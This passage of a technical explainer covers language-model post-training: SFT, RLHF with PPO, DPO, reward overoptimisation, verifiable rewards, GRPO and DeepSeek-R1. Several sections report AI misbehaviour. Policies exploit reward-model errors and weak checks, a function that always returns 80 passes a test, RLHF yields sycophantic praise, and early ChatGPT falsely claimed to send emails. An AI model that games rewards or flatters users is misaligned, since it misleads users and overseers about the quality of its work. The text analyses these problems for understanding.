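One of these was LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. It extended the method to images by joining CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, a language model with 13 billion weights. The researchers first froze both networks and used 595,000 captioned images to train only the small layer between them, so that it would convert image embeddings into a form the language model could use. They then trained this layer and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images.

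Hardly any such examples existed, so the researchers had GPT-4 write them. The version they used could not take images as input, so for each photo they gave it several captions written by people and a list of the objects with their positions. From captions about a group packing luggage into a car, it wrote a question about what challenges the people faced and an answer worded as if by someone looking at the photo.

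LLaVA scored 85.1 on a test of 90 questions about 30 images, and the same model without the instruction data scored 21.5. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the scores are relative to GPT-4's own answers. The test favoured LLaVA because the questions came from the same procedure as its training data and the judge could not see the images. On 24 more varied images with detailed human descriptions, LLaVA scored 67.3 and BLIP-2, an earlier model, scored 38.1. The choice of judge cannot explain the whole gap between 21.5 and 85.1. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) also attributes most of LLaVA's behaviour to the instruction data and little to its architecture, which it presents as a minimal template for models of this kind.

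### What developers use in 2026

Companies that build models still run supervised fine-tuning on billions of tokens, as the openly documented models show, but their customers' options have changed more. OpenAI used to recommend fine-tuning to businesses (Sawers, 2026) and is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers can start new training runs only until January 6, 2027. On the blog of the software company Tessl, Sawers links the decision to stronger models, which need less fine-tuning. That is plausible, but OpenAI's timetable doesn't give a reason. After the closure, OpenAI's self-serve customers will mainly have to rely on prompting.

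Fine-tuning models with public weights has become easier. Thinking Machines opened its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to everyone in December 2025, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). Tinker uses LoRA so that several customers' training runs can share the same hardware, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide in the documentation of a popular training library, explains how to apply the study's findings. LoRA is also still used for specialised image tasks. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes fine-tuning LLaVA with a LoRA variant that saves more memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision.

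Frozen features are still common too, though often inside a larger model, as with the frozen image encoders in most Gemma 4 models.

### The limits of imitation

Supervised fine-tuning needs demonstrations, so a person or model must already be able to do the task. FLAN relied on datasets that other researchers had spent years collecting, and LLaVA relied on a stronger model. Neither source is available for a problem nobody has solved. For long tasks, such as a week of software work, demonstrations may exist but cost too much to collect in large numbers.

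The model also learns the faults in its demonstrations. The loss treats every token of an answer as correct, so if GPT-4 guessed from a caption that a red car was blue, training makes LLaVA more likely to call it blue. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) attributes the tendency of models such as LLaVA to describe things that aren't in the picture to a shortage of good instruction data. LLaVA made other kinds of mistakes too, such as answering yes when researchers asked whether a fridge containing yogurt and, separately, strawberries had strawberry yogurt in it.

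Even with perfect demonstrations, the loss is a poor measure of success. Suppose a repair to the shop's program takes 200 tokens, one of which is the minus sign. If the model gives the minus sign a probability of 0.1 and has a loss of 0.1 on each of the other tokens, its average loss is 0.111. If its loss on the minus sign were also 0.1, the average would be 0.1. The averages differ by only 0.011, but the repair usually fails in the first case.

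A less obvious problem is that the loss formula conditions each token $y_t$ on the earlier tokens of the demonstration, whereas in use the model predicts from tokens it wrote itself. Someone demonstrating the shop's repair opens the right file straight away, so a model trained on that session has no example of what to do after opening the wrong one. It may carry on as if the file were right, because that is how the demonstrations continue.

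On long tasks, such errors add up. If a model makes a mistake at 1 percent of steps and can never recover, it gets through 100 steps without a mistake about 37 percent of the time, and 500 steps less than 1 percent of the time. The real success rate could be lower, since each mistake takes the model further from anything in its training data.

Developers can include demonstrations in which someone makes a mistake and corrects it. Meta's recorded repair sessions for Code World Model include some of these corrections, which probably help. But the model being trained may make different mistakes from those in the recordings. It can practise recovering from its own mistakes only if it makes the attempts itself. An expert could then write the right next step for every situation it gets into, but judging the outcome of the attempt usually takes much less work.

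## Reinforcement learning from human preferences

Many people who could not write a good summary of a long article can tell which of two summaries is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the model. RLHF was the first form of reinforcement learning that developers widely applied to language models.

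### The policy gradient

A policy $\pi$ gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The training software samples answers from the policy, obtains a reward $R$ for each, and moves the weights in the direction

$$g = (R - b)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

averaged over the batch. The term $\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)$ is the change to the weights that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. The baseline $b$ is the reward that the policy earns on average for that prompt, and the difference $R - b$ is the *advantage*. Answers with above-average rewards become more probable, and the others become less probable.

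Three of the eight rollouts on the online shop's bug passed the test, so the baseline is 0.375. Each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.625 and each failing one has −0.375. SFT uses the same formula with a weight of 1 on every demonstration. The policy gradient therefore amounts to SFT on the model's own attempts, with a negative weight on the worse ones.

The baseline makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average direction. Suppose a good answer earned a reward of 101 and a bad one 100. Without a baseline, training would raise the probability of whichever answer the software sampled by almost the same amount, and the good answer would become more likely than the bad one only after a great many samples.

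### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than people can score by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a *reward model* on a small number of human judgments and used it to score the rest. They tested this method on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. After 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well on eight standard tasks as robots trained on the true reward. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated robot could do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula. The results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

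The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave these more consistently than scores. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the two. If the answers have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Chess rating systems predict the result of a game in the same way, from the gap between the two players' ratings.

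The reward model's loss is $-\ln P$ for the choice the person made. If the model scores one answer 1 point above another and the person agrees, the loss is 0.31. If the person disagrees, the loss is 1.31, and gradient descent narrows the gap between the scores. For text, developers usually build the reward model by copying the language model after SFT and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

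### The penalty for moving away

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up the same rally endlessly. They dealt with this by collecting new comparisons as the agent changed. Developers of language models usually add a penalty as well, so that the policy maximises

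$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The sum is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the penalty keeps the answers close to those the reward model has seen and stops the policy from settling on a single kind of answer.

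This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $\pi_{\text{ref}} = Z \pi^* e^{-r/\beta}$ into the objective. The rewards cancel, leaving $\beta \ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

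Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a worse one with reward 0 and a better one with reward 1. The starting model gives the worse answer a probability of 0.9 and the better one a probability of 0.1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the worse answer keeps its weight of 0.9, while the better one's weight rises to $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives the better answer a probability of 0.45.

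| Policy | Probability of better answer | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Optimum | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Always the better answer | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 |

Always giving the better answer earns the most reward, but the penalty is larger than that reward. Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 raises the better answer's optimal probability to 0.86.

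### Proximal policy optimization

For real text, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which has too many terms to compute, so developers use policy gradient to approach the optimum. Generating answers takes a lot of computation, so they want to use each batch for several updates. However, repeated updates on the same batch can change the policy so much that its performance collapses.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which limits how much the policy gains from each batch. For each token, the software computes the ratio $\rho$ of its current probability to its probability when the policy generated the batch. With advantage $A$ and a limit $\epsilon$ of, say, 0.2, PPO maximises the average of

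$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. If a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.10, it stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.12. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1, PPO averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping averaged −0.39, because on one task it ended up far worse than random.

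PPO implementations usually also train a value network, which predicts the reward from each point in an answer to supply the baseline. RLHF with PPO therefore typically involves four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the value network. A later method, GRPO, doesn't use a value network.

### From summaries to InstructGPT

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the approach to language models, but its summarisation models mostly learned to copy sentences from the source, partly because the raters and the researchers had different ideas of a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their raters carefully and checked how often the raters agreed with the researchers. People preferred summaries from their model with 1.3 billion weights to those written by the original posters 61 percent of the time, compared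 with 43 percent for a supervised fine-tuned model ten times the size. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered the preference rates by only about 5 percentage points.

OpenAI then extended the method from summaries to requests of all kinds. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the result, InstructGPT, which they trained from GPT-3 in three steps:

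1. About 40 contractors wrote model answers for SFT, which used some 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the pairs trained a reward model with 6 billion weights.
3. PPO trained the policy on another 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring the answers.

Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the information provided, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

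Reinforcement learning produced only part of this gain, since SFT alone already beat GPT-3 prompted with examples. PPO added a clear further improvement, and raters who had produced none of the training data liked the results about as much as those who had. Raters also preferred InstructGPT 78 percent of the time to a GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN datasets. Much of FLAN consists of classification and short questions, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted the model to write something or suggest ideas.

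### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts by solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so $\beta \ln Z(x)$ cancels, and with it the sum that no computer could work out. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

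$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

In the two-answer example with $\beta = 0.5$, the better answer's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.45 and the worse answer's fell from 0.9 to 0.55. The expression in the large brackets is $0.5 \times (\ln 4.51 - \ln 0.61) = 1$, which equals the reward gap. If 73 percent of raters prefer the better answer, this same policy minimizes the average DPO loss.

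DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, as SFT does on demonstrations, so the model generates no new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that it did at least as well as PPO on summaries and short dialogues in experiments with models of up to 6 billion weights. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes its training as simpler and more stable. However, the penalty can stop restraining the model, because real datasets often contain only one judgment of each pair, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the preferred answer's probability approaches 1.

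### Too much optimisation

A policy trained against a reward model also learns to exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on these, and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The true reward at first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it followed

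$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4 nats. By 55 nats, the policy is no better than it was before training.

Random errors in the reward model could explain why the true reward rises more slowly than the predicted one. If each score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, half of any predicted gain is real. But this would not explain why the true reward eventually stops rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have some other form or that something else is wrong too. One likely cause is that the reward model overrates certain answers unlike any in its training data, and the policy learns to produce them.

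Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. For a given distance from the starting model, the true reward was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty only had the effect of stopping training early. The researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward.

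Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. If it holds more widely, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by at most about 40 percent.

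### Flattery

Even a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly will reward flattery if people like it. Researchers call the resulting behaviour *sycophancy*, where the trained model agrees with users or praises them at the expense of accuracy.

Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and raters prefer praise to frank criticism 60 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives praise a reward advantage of 0.41. If the starting model praises such plans 20 percent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy praises them 94 percent of the time. The raters' slight preference leads to nearly constant praise because the policy maximises the reward instead of reproducing their 60–40 split.

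Ouyang and colleagues suspected that a similar process made InstructGPT hedge, though they didn't measure flattery. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. They had told the raters to reward humility, and the reward model had probably learned to give hedged answers higher scores. The preferences also came from a small group of raters, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

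In Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, argued that RLHF felt very safe because the model is "just trying to produce a message that is pleasing to a human" and has no further aim. That may ease worries about dangerous goals, but training a model to please people also makes flattery hard to avoid. If raters can't tell that a pleasing answer is false, it receives as much reward as a true one.

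### Conduct and ability

Aouad and colleagues report that learning from preferences is still a normal part of post-training in 2026. Some developers leave it out, as Meta did for Code World Model. The leading companies publish too little to show how much of their training still depends on it. It remains useful for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and tact, whereas a program can score much of mathematics and coding.

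RLHF has mostly changed how models behave. Schulman told Patel that a base model can take on many personas and that post-training narrows these to a helpful assistant. This can take very little data. Early versions of ChatGPT claimed to have sent emails or called taxis, and about 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things largely fixed the problem. Training the largest version of InstructGPT also took little computation, 1.6 percent of the amount used to pretrain GPT-3.

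The formula for $\pi^*$ suggests one reason why problem-solving improved less. Suppose the starting model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts. If correct proofs have a reward advantage of 1 and $\beta = 0.25$, the optimal policy finds one about once in 18,000 attempts. A smaller $\beta$ would raise this rate but also let the policy move further into the region where the reward model is unreliable.

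InstructGPT's test results are consistent with this. RLHF at first made the model worse at reading comprehension and at translating French, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, though InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on some of these tests. Conduct and ability are hard to separate, however. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions, but GPT-3 may already have had much of that knowledge.

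The raters' knowledge is another limit. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their raters to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for. A rater who can't check a difficult proof can judge only how convincing it looks, and training on such judgments makes proofs more convincing without making them more correct. If a problem has a known answer, a program can check the result, so no rater is needed.

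## Reinforcement learning from answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result. The program might give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) points out that this avoids the over-optimisation that affects learned reward models. The check itself may still have gaps that the policy can exploit.

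### What a program can check

For a mathematics question with a known answer, the software extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the reference. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on test cases. For a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used answers and test cases to train its R1 models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training tasks included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs from GitHub, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check.

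All of these checks can reward a bad solution. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time. A flawed derivation that happens to reach the right number also earns it, since the reward depends only on the final answer, as *Know What You Know* (2026) notes. In the online shop's program, a function that always returned 80 would pass the test.

DeepSeek's researchers tried to close such gaps for about 7,700 contest problems whose official test cases were not public. They had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs that generate test inputs. They threw out any test that known correct solutions failed, then selected remaining tests that caught known wrong solutions. These tests protect well against mistakes that people have already made, but a model in training may make new ones that the tests miss.

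### GRPO step by step

A popular algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO's value network is often about as large as the policy, and predicting the reward is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written so far. GRPO drops the value network and compares several attempts at the same question:

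1. The policy makes a group of $G$ attempts at one question.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$.
3. The software computes the advantage of each attempt from the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

4. It applies $A_i$ to every token in the attempt and updates the weights with PPO's clipped objective. The original version also includes a KL penalty.

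Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25. The variance is $(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8 = 0.1875$, so the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.43 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.43 = -0.58$. (Some versions divide the variance by seven instead of eight, including the one in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). The advantages are then +1.62 and −0.54.)

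| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from that group's rewards, even though generating the attempts took as much computation as for any other group.

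*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) explains that all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. Training on a correct attempt that starts with a blunder therefore makes the blunder more probable too. This effect mostly cancels out over many groups, because blunders are more common in attempts that fail.

### Why the base model has to be good

If the model solves a question with probability $p$, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. This probability is 25 percent for $p$ = 3.5 percent and 4 percent for $p$ = 0.5 percent. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, about one group in 125,000 contains a success.

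*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the deliberately simple task of reproducing one film quotation. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5 percent of the time made no visible progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. A 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model that started at about 0.5 percent never learned it. Because these models also differ in size, the researchers then changed the starting probability within the same model. Reinforcement learning worked quickly after some SFT on the quotation, but failed after training that suppressed it.

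DeepSeek had similar trouble with real mathematics. It measured progress on AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a number. Its first base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, made no meaningful progress and started repeating themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion weights or more improved substantially. Size is not the only factor, though. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 percent for its ordinary instruction-tuned version.

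### o1 and thinking time

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. The company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to write a long *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text before the answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74 percent on AIME 2024 with a single attempt per question. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, the post reports 12 percent in one place and 9 percent in another. In programming contests, o1 reached the 89th percentile, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o.

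The more important result was a pair of graphs showing that o1's AIME accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of reinforcement learning, and also rose with the amount of computation the model used to think about each question. Both graphs had logarithmic scales, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. Still, developers now had two ways to improve a model besides more pretraining. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe.

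More thinking time helps because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. A longer chain of thought gives it more computation in total, and each intermediate result it writes down becomes input for the tokens that follow.

An older way to use more computation is majority voting, where the software samples many answers and picks the most common. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) report that voting raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6 to 50.3 percent on the MATH set of competition problems, but the gains levelled off before 100 samples. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent, while R1, which reasons at length, scored 79.8 percent with one attempt. Independent samples can't build on each other, but a model writing one long chain of thought can go back and correct an error.

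R1 also thinks longer on harder problems. On competition problems from 2024, it used under 7,000 tokens for simple ones and over 18,000 for the hardest. It solved 61.8 percent of the problems with an average of 8,793 tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent with an average of 711. Combining long reasoning with voting raised R1's AIME 2024 score to 86.7 percent.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a training recipe that other developers could follow. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, and skipped SFT. The only instruction in the prompt was to write the reasoning between two markers and then the answer between two others. The model received equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for using the markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen policies exploit such models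 in long training runs.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts. In the September 2025 *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues report that the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024 and reached 86.7 percent with a majority vote.

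The model's reasoning also got steadily longer, although no reward depended on length. This was probably because attempts in which the model checked its work were correct more often, so GRPO made checking more likely. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and surged after about 8,000 steps, which the researchers call an "aha moment". But at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Some of the surge in "wait" may have come from this higher limit.

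R1-Zero had no demonstrations in post-training, but its pretraining data contained plenty of worked mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up reasoning habits from those answers. The experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B matters because that model came out in August 2024, before o1, so its training data could not have included o1-style reasoning. Reinforcement learning still improved it a great deal. Whether reinforcement learning created such abilities or brought out existing ones is a separate dispute.

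Memorised answers could also explain the high scores, since AIME 2024 questions were online before training ended. The researchers removed matching text from the training data but admit that paraphrases could have remained. R1, the finished model, scored 75 percent on AIME 2025, which took place after its training, so memorisation can explain at most a small part of the result.

### From R1-Zero to R1

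R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. The base model had trained mostly on these two languages, and the reward didn't depend on which one the model used. R1-Zero was also poor at writing and general conversation. DeepSeek's researchers added four stages to turn the method into a usable product:

1. **First SFT.** They collected R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions to thousands of problems. People and a language model rewrote these in a more natural style, and the base model trained on the results.
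2. **First reinforcement learning.** This stage used the same kind of rewards as R1-Zero, plus one for the proportion of words in the intended language.
3. **Second SFT.** They sampled several solutions per problem from the new model and kept only the correct ones, a method called *rejection sampling*. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added 200,000 on writing, translation and other tasks.
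4. **Second reinforcement learning.** This combined checked answers with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General conversation (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After first SFT | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After second SFT | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
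| R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The four stages together added only two points on AIME, and R1 scored 78.8 on a Chinese mathematics contest, below R1-Zero's 88.1. The stages mostly improved the model's conduct, much as InstructGPT's training had. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward, which was meant to make the reasoning more readable, kept it in one language but slightly lowered the coding score.

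The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) argues that developers can safely add preference rewards only after the model's reasoning is well established.

### Distilling reasoning into smaller models

DeepSeek also used R1's solutions to train smaller models. In this kind of *distillation*, a strong "teacher" model writes solutions, and SFT trains a smaller "student" model on them. The training set was the 800,000 examples (about 4.3 billion tokens) from R1's second SFT stage.

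A 32-billion-weight Qwen base model scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of direct reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent when it was trained by distillation instead. A distilled model with only 1.5 billion weights reached 28.9 percent, three times GPT-4o's score.

Distillation has two advantages over reinforcement learning for a small model. It trains the model on every token of a solution, while reinforcement learning gives a whole attempt one score. It also doesn't depend on the small model's own early successes, because the larger model has already found strategies that the small one might never find. R1's chains of thought also contain many mistakes and corrections, so they show how to recover from a mistake, which ordinary demonstrations rarely do.

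A student model may need few examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained the same Qwen base model on fewer than 1,000 of R1's solutions to old AIME problems. The resulting model could beat three published models trained with reinforcement learning on larger sets of questions. About 15 percent of the solutions were wrong, and the researchers kept them in the training set. This suggests that the student mainly learned a way of working through problems, since so few examples could hardly teach it much new mathematics.

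The size of the advantage varies. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's results with those of the French company Mistral. DeepSeek's distilled model led by 13 points on average across several tests (71.6 against 58.5), but Mistral's led by less than 2 (60.7 against 58.9). Distillation also requires training the teacher first, and DeepSeek's researchers concluded that surpassing human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

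Because distillation works so well, a company that shows users its model's full reasoning also gives competitors training data. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought and listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

By 2026, DeepSeek was also using distillation to build its largest models. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, using SFT and then GRPO for each. It then merged the experts into one model through *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own attempts and the loss compares its probabilities with the teacher's. This loss is the KL divergence used in the RLHF objective, with the teacher in place of the starting model. The student gets feedback on every token, as in SFT, but on text it wrote itself, including its mistakes.

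### Changes to GRPO

Recipes published in 2026 still build on GRPO but change many of its parts. A lot of the changes come from DAPO, a 2025 variant.

*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes DAPO as training only on groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt. This keeps groups that give no training signal out of the batch, though the model still has to generate them.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) describes dropping the KL penalty as recent practice. The penalty is less necessary when a program checks answers by comparing numbers because, unlike a reward model, the program is as reliable for unusual answers as for typical ones. Dropping the penalty also saves memory, because the software no longer needs a frozen copy of the model.

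**Looser clipping.** PPO's usual clipping limit of 0.2 lets a token's probability rise by 20% before the token stops contributing to the update, so a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one of 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Rare tokens therefore gain little, and the policy may settle on a few habitual ways of answering, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. DAPO counters this by setting a higher limit for increases than for decreases, for example 0.28 and 0.20. DeepSeek used a limit of 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage because tighter limits stopped too many tokens from contributing to the update.

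*AIS* (2026) does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. In the table for groups of eight, which includes the division, the total advantage of the correct attempts is 2.65 with one success and 4 with four successes, so the harder question gets 66 percent as much weight as the easier one. Without the division, the totals are 0.875 and 2, and the harder question gets 44 percent as much weight.

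DAPO gives every token equal weight by averaging over all tokens in the group of attempts. The usual GRPO formula first averages over the tokens in each attempt, so a token in a 10,000-token attempt counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token attempt. Tokens in long attempts therefore get less credit when the reasoning is correct and less blame when it is wrong.

**One ratio per attempt.** GSPO, another variant, clips whole attempts instead of single tokens. According to *UP* (2026), GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which keeps the updates from becoming too noisy on long attempts. If one token has doubled in probability and another has halved, the geometric mean of their ratios is 1.

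*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for advanced science and mathematics questions, combines several of these changes. It drops the KL penalty and the standard deviation, uses DAPO's clipping, and ignores attempts that reach the length limit. It also multiplies the rewards for correctness and format instead of adding them as R1-Zero did, so a correctly formatted wrong answer earns nothing rather than half the maximum reward.

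### Rewards where no exact check exists

Many useful tasks have no test or single correct answer. The smallest change to the checking method is to have a language model compare an answer with a reference, so that "one half" and "0.5" count as the same. DeepSeek's researchers found such judges hard to exploit when the answers were a phrase or a sentence long, but less suitable for long pieces of writing.

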